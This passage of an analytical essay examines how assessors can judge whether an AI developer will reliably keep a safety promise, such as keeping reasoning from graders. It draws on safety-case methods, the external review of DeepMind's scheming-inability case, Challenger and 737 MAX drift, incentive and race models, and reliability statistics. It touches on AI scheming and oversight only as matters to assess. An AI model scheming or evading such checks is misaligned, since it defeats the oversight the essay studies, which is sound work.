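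This makes ALARP a good test of what a company should attempt, but a poor guide to whether it will keep its promise. If all the affordable safeguards are weak, a company can adopt every one of them and still leave the risk too high. Regulators therefore also need a limit on the risk they will tolerate. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the British government, recommends that ministers set that limit rather than leave it to each regulator.

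The same review would weaken the test itself. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, it recommends asking what is proportionate, instead of whether a measure is grossly disproportionate. The firm also quotes a court that called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law's wording. In March 2026, the government promised the UK Parliament an independent panel on how to interpret tolerable risk, along with revised guidance from regulators. Under the proposed test, the company in the example might no longer have to buy the £300,000 safeguard.

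### How a safety case fits together

A safety case sets out how inspections, test results and staffing records are supposed to support a conclusion, since they don't establish one by themselves. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a demanding version in which the people writing a case actively look for reasons it might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports a view one already holds.

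*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the parts of an assurance case. A *claim* states that something has a property, for example that no grader received any reasoning this year. *Evidence* establishes relevant facts, such as logs of what each grader received. An *argument* is the rule that takes us from the evidence to the claim. It may need a *side claim*, in this case that the logs record everything the graders read. A *defeater* is a doubt about any of these. For example, the possibility that a debugging tool could pass text to the graders without logging it would be a defeater for the side claim, and the clean logs would then be weak evidence for the main claim.

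*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that a company's monitoring detects every novel cyber attack within a day. Whoever writes a safety case must respond to each defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, changing the system or the case to deal with it, or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. For the debugging tool, the company might show that no grader can open the file, or remove the tool and check the earlier runs. It might also say that the chance of a leak is small enough to accept, but then someone has to take responsibility for that decision.

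Assurance 2.0 also covers how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a company claims that nothing leaked, and its logs are certain to be clean if that is true. If most leaks would bypass the logs, the chance of clean logs after a leak might still be 80 per cent, so the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the logs would catch nearly every leak, that chance might be only 5 per cent, and the ratio rises to 20. Clean logs are therefore sixteen times stronger as evidence if the company has built the better logs. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much evidence is enough, probably because that depends on how much harm a failure could do.

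### An outside review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six tried the method that year on a safety case Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then examined its logic, weighed its evidence and built arguments against it.

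One of these arguments concerns the case's reliance on tests of the model. The reviewers argue that when a system could cause severe harm, such tests can't justify using it without assurance about the process and the organisation behind it. They give four reasons, and consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence.

Developers keep updating their models, so test results for one version may not apply to the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats the tests. The reviewers cite the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The testing software may also have faults, so someone independent needs to check it. Commercial pressure may lead the developer to relax its safeguards if nobody has the authority to veto a decision. The results also depend on the competence of the people who produce them, and AI testing has no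 competence requirements equivalent to those in established safety-critical industries.

The first reason seems the strongest, because a test of last month's model is not a test of this month's. The point about competence is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the lack of a formal requirement means only that a reader can't rule out that DeepMind's testers were incompetent. Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also co-invented the method.

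DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the published review doesn't report any reply to the criticisms. One obvious reply is that the reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release. They add that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind, and they praise the company for publishing a case that outsiders could examine.

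Tests of the finished model are even less informative about a property of the training process. Two models might give identical answers in every test even if one company's graders had seen the reasoning and the other's had not. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to look at the software, the logs and the people responsible for them.

### Does the process deliver the number?

The main objection to inspecting organisations in this way is that nobody has shown that a prescribed process produces the failure rate attached to it. The draft of IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but still lets a maker that has met all the requirements treat the target for its safety function as achieved.

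A safety function can fail because of a worn part or because of a mistake. When both chances are small, the total chance of failure is close to their sum. Suppose the target is 1 in 100 and engineers calculate that the chance of failure from wear is 1 in 1,000. The function meets the target only if the chance of failure from a mistake is below about 9 in 1,000. Nobody has measured that chance, so engineers rely on the maker's compliance instead. For software such as a company's training code, the chance of failure from wear is practically zero, so almost the entire figure would depend on the maker's compliance.

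Organisations can also follow a process just for show. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" in AI, meaning audits and documents that people produce without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. It also describes how Boeing argued that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The two aircraft differed in ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An appeal to past use can mislead even when the record is genuine. John Fingleton, who chaired the 2025 review of nuclear regulation, made a related complaint in *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*, where he blamed "a mindset that favours process over outcome". The review calls for safety cases to be working documents for operators again instead of paperwork for regulators.

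IEC says its requirements rest on "experience and judgement" from industry. This is a reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't measure how well they work. The 34 incidents show where failures began, but not how many a better process would have prevented. To find that out, we would need to compare similar systems whose makers did and didn't follow the standard.

A better defence of process is that the alternative is weak. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside alone. An assessor who gave up on process would therefore have less evidence and no better estimate of the failure probability. Kroll and colleagues do not want organisations to abandon process either. They recommend traceable decisions, senior safety staff and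 honest self-examination after near misses, and object to procedures that no longer relate to risk.

The objection is right that an inspection can't establish a numerical probability, but the inspection is still useful. An assessor needs no statistics to conclude that a company that can't say who checks its graders' inputs probably has a poor chance of keeping the reasoning out of them. A company with a complete specification, competent staff and independent checks has a better chance, but its good procedures don't show whether that chance is 90 per cent a run or 99.9. Over a hundred runs, a company would almost certainly break its promise at the lower figure and very probably keep it at the higher one.

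## How do incentives show whether a developer will keep at it?

An inspection shows what a company can do in the week the inspectors visit. But a company that promises to keep the chain of thought away from graders has to do so through changes of staff and software, and even when a rival is about to release a better model. The earlier calculation used an assumed 5 per cent risk each quarter that the company would drop the effort. To estimate the real risk, an assessor has to find out which incentives lead people at the company to let the safeguard slip and which lead them to maintain it.

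### How ordinary work wears safeguards away

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures daily work as having three boundaries: the point where costs make the business fail, the point where the workload is more than people will bear, and the point where the work is no longer safe. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures push it towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and under these pressures the variations tend to add up to drift, a gradual loosening of safety practice that nobody decides on and that moves the work steadily towards an accident.

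Having several safeguards can hide a decline in safety. Suppose a company has software that separates the reasoning from the answers, a filter that deletes any reasoning left over, and a final check that rejects grader inputs containing reasoning. If each independently fails one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. An engineer in a hurry turns off the filter because it slows training. Someone on another team turns off the final check without knowing that the filter is off. The chance of a leak is now one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher than before, yet the training runs look the same.

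Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in ship design, cargo, passenger management and scheduling had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He argues that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, a different one would very likely have caused an accident later.

He doubts that wider safety margins are enough, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns help only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people near it. In the example, if an alarm stopped the training run whenever someone disabled a safeguard, the engineer would see at once what the shortcut had done.

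The model describes the forces that move an organisation but doesn't estimate how fast it moves, and Rasmussen supports it mainly with organisations that had accidents. It is still useful to an assessor because the movement can be detected. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that people can do this through leading indicators, which are signs of rising risk that appear before any harm. For the graders, these might include overdue checks and a growing list of exceptions.

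### How NASA learned to accept burnt O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly reinterpret a departure from what they expected as acceptable, until it seems normal.

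The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported the same year, traced the steps:

- **1977:** In a pressure test, the joint opened where its designers had expected it to close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall centre called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, thought the problem minor, and kept the design.
- **1981:** On the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings at all, but the top-level review before the next flight received no report of it.
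- **1982–83:** Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. Several of them went on believing that the backup would nearly always work.
- **1984:** After more damage, engineers calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches. A test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA accepted the erosion, with a margin of about 5 per cent.
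- **1985:** A ring in a related joint lost 0.171 inches, when the latest prediction had been at most 0.070. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which should have halted flights until people agreed that the problem was under control. The booster project manager waived it six times in a row, and the senior officials responsible for launches didn't know that it existed.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. The head of engineering later told the Presidential Commission that he was used to having to prove that the rocket was ready,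 but that night Thiokol had to prove that it wasn't.

He couldn't prove it, although the existing data were more alarming than anyone in the discussion had shown. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The pattern is clear when the flights without damage are included, because all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. An assessor who studied only the training runs in which reasoning leaked could miss a cause in the same way.

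The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". After reading the archives, Vaughan became convinced that people at NASA had mostly followed its procedures and believed the shuttle was safe. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who had broken the rules.

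Vaughan's *System Effects* gives several reasons why they believed it. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Deadlines left no time to study problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The review before each flight had four levels, but the people at the upper levels relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each level passed on the same mistaken conclusion. Vaughan calls this last problem *structural secrecy*, because the way an organisation divides its work can conceal a danger even when nobody is hiding anything.

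NASA's later history suggests that remembering a disaster isn't enough. The Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had come to accept it, much as they had the burnt rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that the safety staff had again been silent.

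### When the regulator relies on the company

An outside regulator might interrupt this process, but only if it can form its own view. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show what happens when a regulator can't.

Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old airframe rather than design a new aircraft, which was quicker and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the pilots could not prevent either plane from crashing.

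The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Barkett and colleagues also cite a congressional finding that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Delegation makes use of the maker's knowledge of its aircraft, which nobody else can match, but the evidence then comes from people whose employer wants the approval. A regulator that delegates therefore needs enough expertise to recognise a bad analysis, as Britain's nuclear inspectors expect of an "intelligent customer".

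### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in these disasters and argue that all four now operate in AI companies. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to wait have to prove there is a danger. *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat each uneventful release as proof that the next will be safe. *Structural secrecy* keeps the safety team's findings from the people who decide on releases. They think the *erosion of independent oversight* is perhaps the furthest advanced, because companies largely write, test and enforce their own safety policies.

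The last point has good support. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary. The evidence on production pressure is thinner. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted, but the works they cite for this include a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model, both too old to be based on how today's companies decide on a release.

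They acknowledge the larger gap, which is that their cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". They chose these cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. If ninety organisations in a hundred drift and two have a disaster, a study of the two will find drift in both. That finding can't show that drift usually leads to disaster, or even that it is more common among organisations that have one.

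Some of the signs are also ambiguous. Safety researchers have publicly resigned from AI companies, and companies have rewritten their safety policies. Either could happen at a company that is drifting or at one that is learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether a company changes its policy after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or loosens it after a competitor's move, which would suggest drift. An assessor could apply this test to Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The test won't always give a clear answer, because in a busy industry almost every revision follows both a safety finding and a competitor's release.

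### Organisations that seem to resist

Starting in the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* included American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers reported that even the most junior person on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations without first asking a superior.

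Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits such organisations share, emphasising that members treat small failures as warnings and let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank. They tell of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Officers sent the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony. Everyone on board learned that they would be praised rather than punished for reporting a mistake, even if the report caused an expensive interruption.

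The political scientist Scott Sagan was less impressed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that the American nuclear arsenal had had a series of close calls that didn't show in its apparently excellent record. The Berkeley studies also have a selection problem, opposite to that of the disaster studies, because their organisations were chosen for their success. To find out how often drift ends in disaster, researchers would need to choose organisations first and then follow them.

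Still, the carriers show that large organisations can keep up demanding habits for years under heavy workloads, though not that a company can do so in a competitive market. A navy doesn't lose customers when it delays a flight to look for a missing tool, but an AI company might lose them if it delays a release. So we need to know what the company would lose by delaying and what it would lose by going ahead.

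### What a purely self-interested company would do

Consider a company that cares only about money. It will keep a safeguard if

C < p × F + L.

Here C is the cost of keeping the safeguard, p is the chance that someone detects its removal, and F is the penalty if they do. L is the extra loss the company should expect from accidents and damage to its reputation if it drops the safeguard.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Suppose that letting graders see the reasoning would break a commitment the act enforces, that keeping it from them would delay a release at a cost of $15 million, and that the chance of detection is 0.2. The expected fine is then at most 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. Even if detection were certain, the fine would be at most one fifteenth of the cost of the delay. The bill that New York's legislature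 first passed in 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million, which is still less than that cost.

The result therefore depends on L. Suppose that dropping the safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the company $6 billion, an expected loss of $6 million. Suppose also that customers have a 0.2 chance of finding out, which would lose the company $50 million of business, an expected loss of $10 million. L is then $16 million and the right-hand side is $16.2 million, so the company keeps the safeguard, but by a small margin.

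Managers have to act on the accident risk they believe in, and the normalisation of deviance can lead them to underestimate it. After an uneventful year without the safeguard on some smaller model, they might decide that the added risk is only 1 in 10,000 a year. But the uneventful year is almost no evidence for this, because the chance of seeing no accident would be 99.9 per cent if the risk were 1 in 1,000 and 99.99 per cent if it were 1 in 10,000. If they believe the lower figure, the expected loss from accidents falls from $6 million to $600,000, and the right-hand side falls from $16.2 million to $10.8 million. Since that is less than $15 million, they drop the safeguard, without making any error in the arithmetic or necessarily seeing this as a gamble.

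The inequality is most useful for spotting promises that a company has little financial reason to keep. It can't show that a company will keep the others. Vaughan's managers did not calculate this way, and a company may have staff who would protect the graders even if it lost money, because they think it right.

### What the state laws change

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company includes its promise about graders in that framework, keeping the promise becomes a legal duty, which might lead the company to promise less.

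New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for each violation after the first. A company that paid the maximum for ten violations would owe $28 million, more than the delay in the example would cost, but the state would have to discover all ten. Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. These requirements probably wouldn't cover the problem with the graders, because a leak of reasoning into training harms nobody at the time and is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident.

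By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If an audit raised p, the chance of detection, from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected fine would increase only from $200,000 to $800,000, but the expected loss of business would grow from $10 million to $40 million, provided that customers learned what the auditor had found. That would be enough for the company to keep the safeguard even if its managers had persuaded themselves that the lower accident risk was correct. The audit gives the company a much stronger incentive here than the fine does, but only if the auditor looks at what reaches the graders and publishes the result.

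Accident victims may also be able to sue, and damages can be much larger than any of these fines. But the victims would usually have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which would be very hard if the carelessness was showing some text to a grader two years earlier. The $6 billion in the example might represent an accident that did $60 billion of harm, with a one in ten chance that the victims could prove their case. If courts made the company pay whenever it had dropped the safeguard, its expected loss from accidents would rise from $6 million to $60 million. But courts can't collect more than a company and its insurers have, so liability gives companies the least incentive to prevent the very largest disasters.

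### What competitors do to the calculation

A developer loses more by delaying when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the extreme case, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster equals its s.

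A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between them. If two teams know each other's capability, we can work out how careful the leader will be. Its lead in capability is d.

If the leader chooses precautions s, the team behind can let it win, which is worth (1 − e) × s. Or it can overtake by cutting its own precautions to just under s − d, which is worth almost s − d. It will let the leader win as long as

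(1 − e) × s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e.

The leader can therefore take precautions (s) of d/e, where d is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.2 and the teams are complete enemies (e = 1), s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is only 0.4, s rises to 0.5. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.02, the chance of disaster is 98 per cent. The paper also concludes, surprisingly, that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another's capabilities, because two teams that know they are nearly equal have the most reason to skimp on precautions.

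Real companies release many models, share the market and answer to customers and courts, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but the model does show why a company's safeguards may depend on the size of its lead. An assessor who sees excellent practice at a company that is comfortably ahead should ask what would happen if a rival caught up.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies can avoid this outcome by changing what they stand to gain and lose. Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other to cooperate, gain more if everyone cooperates, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less by cheating themselves, and would all suffer if nobody cooperated.

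A small example shows how two of these conditions interact. A company that keeps a safeguard gets 10 if its rival does too, but loses 10 if the rival doesn't. If it drops the safeguard, it gets 6 when its rival keeps one and nothing when neither does. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps its safeguard. Keeping is then better if

10q − 10(1 − q) > 6q,

which requires q to be above about 0.71. If the company would lose only 4 when its rival cheated, perhaps because big customers had agreed to buy only from companies with the safeguard, q would need to be only above 0.5.

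The directors in the earlier example who would delay their launch only if every competitor did were in this position. Auditors who could confirm that each company's safeguard was in place would raise q for every company. So information about rivals' safeguards may make a race safer, even if information about their capabilities makes it more dangerous.

### What an assessor can look at

An assessor can examine the arrangements that determine how a company will respond to pressure, even though nobody can work out p, L or q from its accounts.

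*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists some things that are easy to count: whether a safety team exists, how many people it has, and how much computing power it receives. These figures should cover the task in question rather than the whole company. The Presidential Commission found that the NASA engineer with overall responsibility for safety had a staff of 20, but only about a third of one person's time went to the shuttle's reliability and quality (a quarter of one employee's time and a tenth of another's).

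It also matters whom the safety staff report to. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting release dates. An assessor should also check who funds the safety staff, because NASA's remained dependent on the programmes that paid for them even after it set up a separate office.

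It also matters who can stop a release, and whether someone with a deadline can overrule them. A safety team that can only advise may, like Thiokol's engineers, have to prove that there will be a disaster. Barkett and colleagues would instead let a release go ahead only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. An assessor could sensibly ask when anyone last used the power to stop a release. If nobody ever has, the company may have had no reason to, but the assessor has no evidence that the power is real.

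An employee's pay can undo the company's incentives. If a product manager earns a $100,000 bonus for releasing on time and nothing for discovering a leak, she has a reason to look less carefully, even if the company would lose by it. The inequality applies to her too, with her own costs and penalties in place of the company's. Such incentives can also produce the empty safety rituals that Kroll and colleagues criticise. They suggest rewarding "curmudgeons", the habitual critics whom coworkers often find tiresome.

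How a company treats people who raise safety concerns is probably the hardest thing to judge from outside, because dissent that never reaches the right person leaves few records. In late 1985, a Thiokol manager named Robert Ebeling believed that the company should stop shipping rocket motors until it had fixed the joint. When a member of the Challenger commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up a separate chain of command. An assessor could then read a sample of the objections, see who replied and what changed, and ask the people who raised them whether they would object again.

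## How much evidence does "reliably" require?

Suppose a company says that it can reliably keep the chain of thought away from its graders. Nobody can check this until the company puts a number on "reliably". It has to give a failure probability, the unit it applies to (a response, a training run or a year), and how confident an assessor should be that the true figure is no higher. For example, the company could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 training run in 1,000 will leak reasoning to a grader.

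A low leak rate per response can still mean a high leak rate per run. If the rate is one in a million for each response, and a run scores a million responses independently, about 63 per cent of runs will contain a leak.

Published results can leave out the failure rate per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites an example from Anthropic's report on an old model, Claude 2. Four of the 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure shows how many prompts could produce a harmful response, but a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

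When an AI agent can make repeated attempts, the evidence needed also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that has to complete four steps to do something dangerous. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can claim with 97.5 per cent confidence that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

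### The zero-failure bound

The simplest calculation starts from a record with no failures. If each trial has a probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5 per cent or less, a clean record would be surprising, so we can reject that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. The condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

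The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n has to be about 3/p, and n clean trials support a failure rate below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support a failure rate below 1 in 100, a developer needs 299 trials without a failure. For 1 in 1,000 it needs 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it needs 29,956. Kaur compares these figures with eight sets of test prompts that AI researchers commonly use. Seven of the eight are large enough for 1 in 100, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small for 1 in 1,000. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59 per cent chance of completing AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts, without a failure. Kaur argues that developers should publish the upper bound on the failure rate that their tests support, instead of just reporting that they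 saw no failures.

The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were at or above the bound, a clean record this long would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below the bound.

If a company finds a leak during its trials and fixes the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recall this older result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. To meet one reliability target, software needs 4,602 trials in total if it never fails, 9,229 if it fails once, and 13,855 if it fails twice.

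### Proving very high reliability

Critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether there was a way around this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli first considered testing many copies at once. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure. They then considered fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For six experimental programs, finding only the last fault that needed to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

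The remaining hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million uses, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that a feasible test may not reveal this problem. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even if that rate is a thousand times what independence implies. They conclude that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level.

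In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no view about a program, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer in their example must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test adds almost nothing.

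In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers thought their earlier message still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment would recognise a failure.

A promise about graders may not need to meet the reliability standards used for aircraft. Still, a company that does 100 training runs a year would take about 30 years to complete 2,995 without a failure.

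### Adding what the assessor already knows

The rule of three uses only the trial results, but an assessor who has inspected the company's software and staff has other evidence too. Bayesian methods combine the trial results with a *prior*, the assessor's confidence before the trials. Few people can honestly state a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops a cautious alternative. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the claim.

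Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a company's training software can't leak at all. The least favourable assumption about the other 10 per cent is that the leak rate is only just unacceptable, say 1 in 1,000 per run, because a much worse rate would soon show itself. Her odds that the software is sound are therefore 9 to 1, and to be 95 per cent confident she needs 19 to 1. Each clean run multiplies the odds by 1/0.999, so she needs

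(1/0.999)ⁿ ≥ 19/9, or 747 clean runs.

If she starts out 50 per cent confident, she needs 2,943 tests without a failure, almost the same as under the rule of three. If she starts out 10 per cent confident, she needs about 5,140. High initial confidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but with low initial confidence she needs more tests than the classical rule requires.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

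So the source of the 90 per cent matters a great deal. According to Zhao and colleagues, it should come essentially from the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, as the fraction that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. The kind of inspections that safety engineers carry out can serve as the checks, but the historical data is mostly missing, as it is for safety integrity levels. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

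A short history doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we start with no view about it, the chance that it'll succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, the chance is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. If an assessor writes down 90 per cent because the company's engineers seemed impressive, that impression is the only justification for doing 2,000 fewer runs.

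### Why a developer's record is weaker than it looks

AI developers carry out few large training runs. Twelve such runs without a leak are only enough evidence that the leak rate is below 22 per cent. Adding hundreds of small runs to the count helps little if the engineers work differently under the deadline of a large one.

Responses from the same run should not be counted as independent trials. A leak usually comes from software that every response in the run shares, so the responses tend to be all clean or all contaminated. If each of 100 runs scores 10,000 responses and all are clean, counting every response separately would make the rule of three seem to support a rate of 3 in a million. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly results within a group are correlated.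 If ρ is 1, the million responses count as only 100 trials. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they count as about 1,000. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the problem is much worse. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

The software also changes between runs, and results for one version may not apply to the next, as Barrett and colleagues noted about models. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence survives when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death gets new software:

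| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the figure for the original version because the assessor had strong reasons to think the original design was safe, whereas she believes only that the new version is probably no worse. A developer that rewrites its training software every few months may never collect enough runs on any one version.

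Finally, a clean record is evidence only about failures that somebody would have noticed. If the company's checks catch a fraction d of leaks, n clean runs support a leak rate below about 3/(n × d). For 100 clean runs, that limit is 3 per cent if the checks catch every leak and 15 per cent if they catch one in five. The company can estimate d by planting leaks and counting how many its checks find. Similarly, Kaur recommends trying tests for dangerous abilities on a model known to have the ability, and observes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

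### A floor under the risk

All these problems would shrink if the company could run enough good trials. But those trials would not show whether it would still achieve the safety property if its priorities later changed.

Let c be the chance that the company spends next year working under changed priorities, perhaps because a rival has caught up. Let f₁ be its chance of a leak during the year if that happens, and f₀ its chance if it doesn't. Then

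P(leak) = (1 − c) × f₀ + c × f₁.

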